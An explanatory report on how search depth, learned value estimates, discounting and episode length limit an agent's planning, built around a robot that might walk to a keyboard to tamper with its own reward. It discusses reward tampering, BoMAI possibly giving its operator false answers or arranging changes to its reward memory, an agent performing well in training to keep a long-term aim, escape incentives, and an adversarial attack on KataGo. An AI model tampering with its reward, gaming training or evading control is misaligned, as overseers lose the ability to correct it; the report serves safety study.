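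The gap between on-policy and optimal value can therefore close first near the keyboard and then progressively farther back. Suppose training episodes begin at random points in the corridor, and in each round the robot first learns the exact on-policy values and then acts on five-step searches that use them. In the first round, the robot goes to the keyboard only if it starts within two steps of it. From two steps away, going there scores 34.7 and going back scores 34.1. Once the robot arrives, it stays, so the on-policy values of the few states nearest the keyboard jump to between 98 and 100. In the second round the robot goes to the keyboard from up to seven steps away, in the third from up to twelve, and in the ninth it leaves its work station to go there. Starting from the wrong policy takes two more rounds than starting with the keyboard's true value.

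A robot whose episodes all begin at the work station gets none of this practice. The estimate is low, so the robot doesn't walk down the corridor and doesn't get the experience that would raise the estimate.

Some methods change the target so that it doesn't average over bad behaviour. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and bootstraps from the best action at the next state, even if the agent took a different one. A single successful step to the keyboard then counts in full, no matter how often the robot turned back at the same place. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's network on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning and no search. It learned more slowly than standard MuZero and reached a much lower final score. They suggest that search gives a stronger learning signal because Q-learning's targets are noisy and biased. Q-learning also can't benefit from a good action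 until the data contain evidence that the action is good.

### How a long plan gets started

The robot may reach the end of the plan by accident, with a probability that depends on the kind of randomness in its behaviour. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) constructs a problem with two actions per step in which only one exact sequence of H actions can expose an error in a learned model. Random behaviour produces that sequence with probability (1/2)^H. The model, trained like MuZero's to predict rewards, falsely predicts a reward of 100, and a realistic amount of random data will almost never contradict it. The same arithmetic applies to finding a real reward. If the robot chooses randomly between two actions at each step, and only one leads toward the keyboard, it will choose correctly 40 times in a row about once in 1.1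 trillion attempts.

In a corridor, though, the robot can take a step back and still reach the keyboard later. If it is equally likely to step toward the keyboard or away from it (or stay put when it is already at the work station), it reaches the keyboard after 1,640 steps on average. But if training has already taught it to head for work 95 per cent of the time, the average wait is more than 10^51 steps. The robot is therefore much more likely to reach the keyboard by accident early in training, before it has learned a good routine. MuZero's training schedule also reduces exploration over time. In the first half of Atari training, MuZero picks a move with twice as many simulations as another twice as often. In the last quarter, it picks that move 16 times as often.

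Rewards along the way also help, since the agent then doesn't need to find the whole plan at once. Suppose there is another work station halfway down the corridor. Moving there is worthwhile if it gives a reward of more than 0.5/0.99^20, or 0.61, per step. Random movement takes the robot 20 steps in a row in the right direction about once in a million attempts. The robot could find the halfway station this way, stay there to work, and later find the keyboard through another 20 random steps in the right direction. This takes about two million attempts instead of a trillion. The halfway station also changes the on-policy values, because a robot that now works there no longer walks all the way back.

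Without such intermediate rewards, a strong learner can fail completely. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past several deadly obstacles and pick up a key before scoring anything. MuZero scored 0 in the standard test, where the human average was 4,753. Schrittwieser and colleagues don't explain the result, but an agent that rarely or never reached a reward in training would probably score 0. Ape-X and R2D2, two earlier agents that learn values without any search, did better, scoring 2,500 and 2,061.

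Third, the network may generalize from other places. If the robot has gained reward from using other consoles, its network may assign a high value to a corridor that leads to a console it has never touched. At five steps from the work station, the on-policy value is 47.5, and any estimate above 50/0.99^5 = 52.6 gives the walk a higher score than staying. An overestimate of about 5 is enough to start the robot walking. If the robot finds nothing valuable, the experience lowers the estimate. An underestimate isn't corrected in this way, because the robot stays away and collects no data that could raise it.

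Planning can substitute for some of this experience if the world model correctly predicts the results of unfamiliar actions. Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model does this by training agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then comparing the model's predictions with the real environment. The predictions became less accurate as the behaviour being evaluated moved away from the behaviour that had produced the training data, which limited how much planning could improve on existing behaviour. The policy network reduced the problem by steering the search toward familiar actions, where the model was more reliable. For the robot, this would steer the search away from the corridor.

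### How material and king safety gained value in AlphaZero

Chess provides a well-studied case in which means to a distant end acquired value without any reward of their own. McGrath and colleagues saved copies of AlphaZero's network throughout a million training steps and tried to reproduce each copy's value output from concepts that human players use. Their formula was

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

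where each c measures one concept in a position, each w is the weight that gives the best fit, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. They first used only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the piece values in chess manuals, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. AlphaZero had received neither these values nor any reward for winning a piece.

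They then fitted the value output with six broader measures from the chess program Stockfish. Material began to contribute at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) contributed from 32,000 steps onward. Control of space began to contribute late, and its weight stayed fairly low.

With a learned value estimate, a five-step search that ends with an extra queen scores well even if checkmate is another forty moves away. The estimate is high because the side with more material tended to win in the training games. This value is on-policy, so it depends on how well the players in those games could use extra material.

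Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik's observations fit this account. Before seeing the statistical results, he looked at 100 games for each of three pairings between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions and lost it in exchanges. The version from 32,000 steps handled material well but sometimes underestimated the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the version from 64,000. One plausible reason is that it learned from games between players who were not yet good enough to make such sacrifices work. But it also overestimated some of its own attacks, so weak play in those games can't explain all of its errors.

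Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned short tactical sequences before slower positional play. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the depth of AlphaZero's search. At first the policy network spreads its probabilities almost evenly over the moves, so the simulations are scattered and shallow. As it learns to discard poor moves, the same number of simulations can go deeper and reach the consequences of positional choices. To test this explanation, they played matches from tactical and positional openings. The version from 64,000 training steps was stronger than the version from 32,000 by 365 Elo points in tactical openings and 343 in positional ones. The 22-point difference is in the predicted direction, but with 1,000 games in each set it is small enough to be chance.

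The fitted weights are also limited as evidence because, as McGrath and colleagues stress, their methods find correlations. The network may be using something that merely accompanies king safety in most positions. The researchers did find similar concepts in a second training run. They could also tell from the network's internal activity whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and concluded that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead. Part of what looks like a judgment about a static position may therefore be a short lookahead inside the value estimate.

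AlphaZero's network learned more than human concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games, and extracted new concepts from its network that four leading grandmasters then studied. AlphaZero's training target is the result of its own play, which approaches the optimal result only as far as the play does, so the paper's description of it as trained to evaluate positions assuming optimal play is only approximate.

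Chess also suits this kind of learning unusually well. Captures happen in nearly every game, even between players who move at random, so AlphaZero's training games provided evidence about material from the start. The robot gets no comparable evidence about its keyboard until it reaches the keyboard, or until experience elsewhere raises its network's value estimate for going there.

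## Search depth, discounting and episode length as separate limits

However well it is trained, a value estimate predicts only the rewards that the agent's objective counts. A low discount factor makes distant rewards count for less, and rewards after the end of an episode, the period over which training adds up reward, don't count at all. Search depth doesn't change how much any reward counts, so a good value estimate can make up for a shallow search. It can't make up for a low discount factor or a short episode, because an accurate estimate reflects both limits.

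People use the word "horizon" for search depth, discounting and episode length, among other things. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that work on long tasks, describes the field's loose terminology and another meaning of the word: an agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. This measures ability, so an agent could complete tasks that take a person all day even if its training never counted any reward beyond the end of a task.

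### The robot under other discount factors

At γ = 0.98, working forever is worth 0.5/0.02 = 25 to the robot, and leaving for the keyboard is worth 0.98^40 × 50 = 22.3. Staying is better, so a perfect planner stays, whatever its search depth. More generally, walking d steps to a keyboard is worthwhile only if γ^d is greater than 0.5, because the keyboard gives twice as much reward per step as the work.

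| Discount factor | Working for ever | Leaving at once | Farthest keyboard worth the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 2.6 | 13 steps |
| 0.98 | 25 | 22.3 | 34 steps |
| 0.99 | 50 | 66.9 | 68 steps |
| 0.997 (MuZero on Atari) | 166.7 | 295.6 | 230 steps |

The distances in the last column depend on what the robot gives up and what it could gain. At γ = 0.98 the robot won't set out from its work station, but if someone carried it three steps down the corridor, it would go on to the keyboard (worth 23.7) instead of going back (23.5). In the AIXIjs demonstration, tampering raises the reward to about 10^16 per step, and for that much the robot would walk more than 1,800 steps even at γ = 0.98. Discounting is therefore a weak protection unless something also caps the reward that tampering can produce.

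Lowering the discount factor only in the search is not enough, because it affects only the simulated steps. If a designer sets γ to 0.98 in a five-step search but takes the leaf values from a network that learned them at 0.99, walking for five steps scores 0.98^5 × 70.34 = 63.6 and working for five steps scores 62.9, so the robot leaves.

### The robot in episodes

Without discounting, an episode of T steps gives the robot a reward of 0.5T if it works throughout. If it leaves at once, it gets nothing for 40 steps and then 1 per step, for a total of T − 40. Leaving yields more reward only if the episode lasts more than 80 steps. In a 60-step episode, the robot gets 30 for working and 20 for leaving, so a perfect value estimate would lead it to stay.

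With γ back at 0.99, the episode has to last 108 steps, which is also the search depth the robot needed without a leaf value. The two calculations are the same because in both cases nothing after the last step counts. This may be why people so easily mistake a short search for a short-term objective.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a short-sighted planner as a safety measure. The agent acts indefinitely, but each time it plans, it counts only the reward from the next N steps. It therefore never works to gain new capabilities that would benefit it only after more than N steps. This protection would disappear if a designer added a good estimate of the value of what follows step N.

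A planning window also moves with the agent, whereas the end of an episode is fixed. Suppose the robot adds up its reward over the next 70 steps without discounting. Walking straight to the keyboard earns 30 and working earns 35, so the robot stays. If a station halfway down the corridor gives a reward of 0.71 per step, moving there earns 50 × 0.71 = 35.5, so the robot goes. It then looks 70 steps ahead from the station. Going on to the keyboard earns 50 and staying earns 49.7, so it continues to the keyboard. In a single 70-step episode, it would reach the station with only 50 steps left. Going on would then earn 30 and staying 35.5, so it would stay at the station.

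The end of an episode limits a value estimate only if the training targets stop there too. At the last step, the target should be the final reward alone. Programmers sometimes add the discounted estimate for the state that would have come next, because they consider the time limit just a convenience for collecting data. With γ = 0.99 and 60-step episodes, working is worth 22.6 and leaving 12.2 if the targets stop at the end of the episode. If the targets include the added estimate, the value estimates approach those for an endless task, 50 and 66.9, and the robot leaves.

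Short episodes don't prevent quick tampering either. If the keyboard is only four steps away, the robot gets 6 for leaving and 5 for working in a ten-step episode. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents that value only immediate reward, similarly argues that an agent seeking a person's approval would have a reason to alter that person's brain chemistry if it could do so quickly enough.

### An agent in a sealed room

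The episode can instead end when the agent gains access to the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent designed around this rule, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves. The agent then gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and the next episode starts only when an operator begins it.

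BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the total reward of the current episode, without discounting. The argument that it has no motive to seize power outside the room goes as follows:

1. The agent values only the reward of the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. The episode is over by then, and the operator has already given all its rewards.
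4. Nothing the agent brings about outside can therefore increase the reward it values.

BoMAI searches to the end of the episode, working out the best possible plan under the world model it considers most probable. All the protection comes from the objective and the door, and the argument also holds for long episodes. Suppose the robot had 1,000-step episodes that ended, with no further reward, as soon as it left its work station. Working would earn it 500 and leaving 0, although in an ordinary episode of that length leaving would earn it 960.

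Cohen and colleagues point out a weakness in the third step. The operator's rewards are stored in a computer's memory, where someone could change them later. BoMAI has to learn what its reward is, and if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the hypotheses "my reward is what the operator types" and "my reward is what the memory holds" fit its experience equally well. An agent that believes the second might persuade the operator to start something outside that later alters the memory.

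To favour the first hypothesis, BoMAI gives more initial weight to world models that need less memory during an episode. The initial weight of a model with ℓ memory cells is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.5 each additional cell halves the weight. A model of the room alone can leave updates to the outside world until after the episode. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

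The formal result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the models BoMAI considers from the start include the true environment and the behaviour of a human mentor who chooses its actions in exploratory episodes. This makes the agent impossible to build, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The second is that any sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous dependence on outside events uses more memory than the true one. Under these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent.

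The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked at ten simulated control tasks and found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median on each. In tasks with two to four state variables, the widest layer had between 8 and 24 units. In two tasks with 24 variables, it had 400 and 1,600. Larger environments therefore seem to need larger networks, but the programmers chose those sizes, and the tasks had little in common. The assumption is about a model of one room and a model of the same room plus the outside world. Cohen and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest comparing models of that kind as a next step.

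The theorem also doesn't establish when the agent becomes harmless. In the 2020 version of their first paper, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They also think it could rarely blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside, because it can act there only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing. The operator could still fall for a false but convincing answer, and BoMAI has an incentive to give one if doing so earns more reward.

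### A short objective inside a longer selection process

A designer who sets the discount factor to 0 may still get an agent that gives up reward now for more later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The agent doesn't observe that move, but its reward depends on it:

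| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent averages 0 per step if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the learner should defect. Krueger and colleagues trained such learners in the ordinary way, and the learners almost always defected.

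They then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and, every T steps, overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although their rewards and discount factor had not changed.

Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes of the cooperation. The outer loop might select learners whose earlier cooperation was now raising their reward. It might also respond to a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and so gets a higher reward. The second cause could operate even at T = 1, where population-based training still produced cooperation. To separate the two, they replaced the outer loop with one that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared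 only when T was greater than 1, as it would if the first cause were responsible.

To isolate the second cause, the researchers removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0. The learner kept an average reward for each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into cooperating most of the time. Once it was mostly cooperating, switching to defection gave a reward of 1/2 the first time and −1/2 on each repetition, which soon lowered the average for defection again. But the learner settled into cooperation only when the researchers set its starting point by hand, with one invented memory of mutual defection and a first state of cooperation. Otherwise, it always came to defect.

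Of these experiments, only the Q-learning test used a value estimate, and with γ = 0 that estimate covered just the next reward. Q-learning failed the test because it couldn't tell which row of the table it was in. The population experiments had no value estimate. Each learner's policy was a single adjustable number, and the outer loop compared rewards the learners had already received. Examining a system's value network would therefore not reveal this kind of leak.

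An outer loop would matter if the robot's tampering outlasted the episode. Suppose episodes last 60 steps and there is no discounting. Once the robot changes the computer, the change persists and every later step gives a reward of 1, wherever the robot is. A robot that leaves to tamper gets a total reward of 20 in the first episode instead of 30, so training on single episodes discourages tampering. In the second episode it gets 60 instead of 30. A developer who keeps the robots with the highest totals over two episodes will favour those that tampered, which total 80 rather than 60. If the developer restores the computer after every episode, this advantage disappears.

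Krueger and colleagues tried a similar remedy called context swapping. It moves learners among copies of the environment, so that a different learner receives the later benefits of each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation was still as high as 20 per cent with ten learners and T = 1. Swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed its audience faster. The additional change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so testing weak systems may not reveal the problem.

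### Longer aims from short training

Even without an outer loop, training on short episodes doesn't guarantee an agent that cares only about the current episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, in which only near-term reward shapes the agent, from myopic cognition, in which the agent pursues only near-term results. An agent rewarded separately for each day's stamps might learn the aim "collect as many stamps as possible", because an aim with no deadline is simpler than one with a daily deadline. A language model could also acquire long-term aims by imitating people who have them.

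Training may fail to remove an aim that extends past the episode. An agent that has such an aim and understands its situation could do well in training so that training leaves the aim unchanged. Its rewards would then match those of an agent that cared only about the current episode. This argument assumes that the long-term aim is already present, or that training produces such an aim by chance more easily than it corrects the agent's short-term aims.

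*Open Problems with Myopia* adds the possibility that an agent with short-term aims reasons in a way that has long-term effects. In one example, pressing a button gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes 10 points from its successor in the next. An agent that counts only its own episode would press if it considered only what its action causes. But if it expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does, and treats its own choice as evidence of what the predecessor chose, it may conclude that it will end up with 1 − 10 = −9 points if it presses and 0 if it refrains. It then refrains, which benefits the next agent.

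None of these routes requires a learned value estimate. In a more ordinary route, a person estimates the distant future. Suppose a reviewer rewards a programming agent at the end of each day according to how many users a new feature is likely to bring over the next year. The agent's objective covers only one day, but it can earn more reward by learning to predict the same long-term results that the reviewer does. Some training methods deliberately use an overseer's foresight in this way, so that the agent needn't learn from the later results of its own actions.

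### Unbroken streams of experience

David Silver, a co-author of the AlphaZero and MuZero papers, and Richard Sutton want to remove the episode limit. Their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes agents that learn mainly from their own actions over a long and continuous life. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their description of agents with their own "stream of experience", like a human's. They argue that today's language-based systems mostly pursue results within one short interaction and carry little over to the next.

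Silver and Sutton want longer objectives because many worthwhile goals need them. Improving someone's health, learning a language and making a scientific discovery can all require steps that bring no immediate benefit or even do some harm at first. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, their proposal relies on value functions and temporal abstraction (planning in larger units than single actions). The agent would therefore use learned values to pursue the longer objective.

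BoMAI and this proposal make opposite trade-offs between selectivity and the range of work the agent can do. If the robot's corridor led to a better work station that gave a reward of 1 per step, the calculations would be the same as for the keyboard, so a discount factor of 0.98 or an episode of 60 steps would rule out that move as well as tampering. Limits on the objective treat useful investment and seizing the reward alike if both produce the same rewards at the same times. BoMAI's door rule is more selective, because it allows long projects inside the room, but it confines the agent to work that an operator can do by exchanging text.

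Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents could be harder to control. According to The Decoder, they also suggest that continuous interaction could make the agents safer by letting them notice the unintended effects of their actions. This would help with mistakes that lower the agent's reward. But further experience would only confirm to the robot at the keyboard that tampering increases its reward.

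### What a rule on long-term planning would have to measure

Some researchers want to restrict agents that plan over long periods, so it matters in practice whether a law could draw this line. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

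Cohen and colleagues think that safety tests are unlikely to expose the danger in a sufficiently capable agent of this kind. They would therefore forbid developers to build one and strictly control the resources needed to do so. They also call for mandatory reporting.

The definition depends on the period over which the agent judges its plans, not on how many steps it simulates. A five-step planner with optimal leaf values fits it, because the robot prefers the walk for rewards that begin 40 steps away. It is less clear whether a one-step planner with the same values "produces plans", since it also reaches the keyboard but its plan at any moment is a single action. *Position* (2025), which argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, notes that a developer can even train the results of planning into a fast system that needs no further planning.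 A regulator would have to read the definition broadly to include such a system.

A rule that limited search depth would do much worse. A ten-step limit would allow the one-step robot that goes to the keyboard but forbid a 107-step planner with no leaf value, which never leaves its work. It would also forbid a long search at γ = 0.98, which keeps the robot at its station, and BoMAI in any episode longer than ten steps. Developers could comply by moving foresight from the search into the value network, as they already do to save computation.

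A regulator could learn more from the training code, which contains the discount factor in the value targets and the treatment of the last step of each episode. Development records could show what carries over between episodes, and over what period the developer compares agents before deciding which to keep. The regulator would also need to know how people set the rewards, since the code for the programming agent would show one-day episodes even though its reviewer is thinking a year ahead.

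## What game-playing and control systems show about short search

The robot in the corridor reaches the keyboard with a one-step search if its leaf values are accurate, but without them it never leaves the work station, even with a 107-step search. Researchers can measure how much real systems depend on their value estimates by restricting or removing the search and recording how far performance falls. Most of this evidence comes from games, but two studies from 2026 are on robot arms.

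### How deep MuZero needs to search

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero with its search tree limited to one, two, three or five steps, or with no limit, while keeping the number of simulations the same. They then tested the policy network without any search. In most of their eight tasks, the limit made little difference. Deeper trees helped in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in Go on a 9 × 9 board. But even in Sokoban and Go, a two-step tree was enough for reasonable performance. In Minipacman, a simplified maze game, deeper trees worsened results.

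The number of simulations mattered more than the search depth. More simulations during training generally helped, though too many hurt performance in several tasks. Two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms. Pac-Man well.

Search also mattered less after training than during it. Agents that searched only in training reached a median of 90.3 per cent of full MuZero's score. Only Acrobot and Go showed much benefit from search during testing. In a separate experiment on seven of the tasks (all but Go), raising the number of simulations to 625 left the median score 4.7 percentage points below the score at the usual setting. This is roughly what one would expect if training had already moved most of the benefit of search into the networks.

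Hamrick and colleagues also conclude, more cautiously, that many popular test tasks may not require much reasoning. If so, the success of shallow search reflects the choice of tasks as much as the quality of the value estimates.

### One step of lookahead over random play

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how demanding such tasks are. They collected 155 environments without randomness: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games, and 33 small grid worlds. For each one, they listed every state and calculated exactly what each action is worth if all later actions are random. They then checked whether always taking the action with the highest of these values gives the best possible return.

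In 104 of the 155 environments, or 67 per cent, a planner needs only one step of lookahead, even if its leaf values assume that the agent will behave at random from then on. One step is enough because the values, though far too low, rank the actions correctly.

This property was also associated with success in ordinary training. PPO, a popular learning algorithm that does no planning, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of the environments. Looking one step ahead and then assuming random play was enough in 80 of those 95 (84 per cent), but in only 24 of the 60 where PPO failed (40 per cent). Laidlaw and colleagues generalize the property into the "effective horizon", roughly the number of steps a planner must search exhaustively before random play from the leaves identifies the best action.

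The robot's corridor is a problem of the harder kind. If the robot moves at random after its first action, working first is worth 3.82 and walking first is worth 2.89. A random walk takes so long to reach the keyboard that discounting removes nearly all of the keyboard's value. A search that uses random play to value its leaves has to look 102 steps ahead before walking scores higher than working, only slightly fewer than the 108 steps it needs with no leaf value.

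We therefore can't conclude from Laidlaw and colleagues' figures that one step is usually enough for long plans. Their episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and researchers chose the benchmarks partly because learning algorithms make progress on them. Random play helps least when a plan brings no reward until the end.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Chess is a harder test, because the result of a good move may appear only dozens of moves later. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed explicit search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, or about 24 years of computing in total. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters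 to predict these estimates. The network plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Memorized positions can't explain the network's puzzle score, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

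Against other programs on Lichess, though, the rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on, that the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, with and without search:

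| Program | Rating with the value network alone | Rating with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

The 270-million-parameter network scored 2299 on this scale without search. Under the usual rating formula, the gaps in the table mean that AlphaZero with search would score about 94 per cent against its own value network, and Leela about 93 per cent. Learned values alone produce strong chess, but adding search makes it much stronger.

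The foresight of Ruoss and colleagues' network also comes from search, because Stockfish produced its training targets. The network may even do something resembling search internally. Among smaller versions with equal numbers of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7 per cent with two layers to 81.3 per cent with sixteen, although the rise was uneven and did not continue beyond sixteen layers. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that extra layers may let a network perform more steps of an iterative calculation.

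According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a newer Leela network called BT4 plays at grandmaster level using its policy network alone, without search or a value estimate. The best programs, including Stockfish and Leela, still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale for computer programs that isn't comparable with the Lichess ratings.

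### Short search in robot arms

Robotics is closer to the situation of an agent that might reach a keyboard, because nobody can supply the exact rules of the physical world. In *Q-Learning with World Models*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as fitting a square nut onto a peg, with a reward only on completion. Their method, QWM, learns a value for each action in each state from what happened to the robot, and uses a learned world model only to choose actions. The policy proposes several actions, the model predicts what each would lead to, and a short tree search combines the learned values along the predicted paths.

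When the researchers compared search depths, a depth of two generally gave the best results. Learning was slower at depth one, and they warn that searching too deep exposes the search to errors in the world model. QWM succeeded on all four tasks in the main comparison, including assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it. With the same amount of training, two established planning methods, TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2, succeeded only at lifting an object. Those methods also use their world models in training and differ from QWM in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search depth.

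QWM also separates search depth from the objective horizon unusually clearly. Its learned values use a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The search applies a second discount to what it finds at deeper levels. Dong and colleagues list a search depth of four and a discount factor of 0.1 per level, so an estimate four levels down counts for one ten-thousandth as much as the estimate for the first action. The search is extremely short-sighted, but the planner chooses between actions using values that extend over hundreds of steps.

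*V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026), a second robotics study, tested tree search with Octo, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulated tasks, Octo alone succeeded 60.2 per cent of the time on average. A tree search guided only by Octo's preferences among actions raised this to 87.4 per cent, with up to 600 seconds of searching per attempt. Adding a learned value estimate to the search did not change the average.

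With 1,800 seconds, the version with learned values succeeded in 91.6 per cent of attempts and the version without them in 88.4 per cent. The largest gain, from 87 to 93 per cent, was in a group of tasks that involved identifying and moving objects. Each average covers 500 attempts, so the overall gap of 3.2 points is about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance.

On the three hardest object tasks, 13 of the 15 failed attempts with the value estimate used up their 600 seconds before the robot moved. The estimates for the states the search considered all lay between −0.01 and 0.02, on a scale where success is worth 1, so they barely helped the search choose among them. Ren and colleagues attribute these near-zero estimates to how far the states were from completing the task.

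Distance may not fully explain the low estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success 100 decisions away is still worth 0.37. But the value function was trained on attempts by Octo without search. Those attempts succeeded only 37 per cent of the time on these tasks, and 92.8 per cent of the states recorded for the tasks came from failed attempts and had a target of zero. Low estimates at the start of a hard task could therefore be fairly accurate on-policy values for a robot that usually fails, but poor guides for a planner that could do better. The same obstacle keeps the robot from starting down its corridor.

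### Winning positions without progress

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network sometimes reached an overwhelmingly winning position and then failed to win. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded the chance of winning as 100 per cent, however many moves the checkmate would take. The network therefore learned nearly the same value for a checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in five. In one game, a small version of the network did not play the quicker win. Because it has no memory of its previous plan, it might switch to a different winning plan at the next move, and the longer this goes on, the more chances it has to make a mistake.

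This is related to the robot that always plans to leave one step later, but it can happen even when the values are correct. Both chess moves win, and their values don't show which one makes progress. A discount factor of 0.99 per move would have helped, because it makes a win in three moves worth 97.0 per cent and a win in five worth 95.1. Instead, when the network and Stockfish both gave all five of the network's best moves a winning chance above 99 per cent, the researchers played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest.

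Explicit search can solve this problem when the end of the game is within the search depth, because it finds the checkmate and can follow the same line on each turn. It doesn't help when the end is far beyond that depth and all the leaves look equally good.

### Go positions that the value network misjudges

Much larger errors remain in programs that play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by playing itself, much as AlphaZero does. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

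The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beat KataGo in nearly every game. Its strategy is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it.

More search reduced the adversary's success, but didn't end it:

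| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, original | None | 100% |
| 2022, original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, original | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, after defensive training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, after defensive training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, after more of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after more of the same | 65,536 | 56% |
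| Separate version, after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

*(The adversary is the same in the first four rows. Later rows use adversaries that trained further.)*

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The results for one million and ten million come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3 per cent is clear. Search also made KataGo's judgment of the decisive positions more accurate. It seems to help where simulated lines reach the capture, but elsewhere KataGo scores the leaves with the same mistaken value estimate.

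The error occurs in more than one sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. People have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it won again using slightly different rings.

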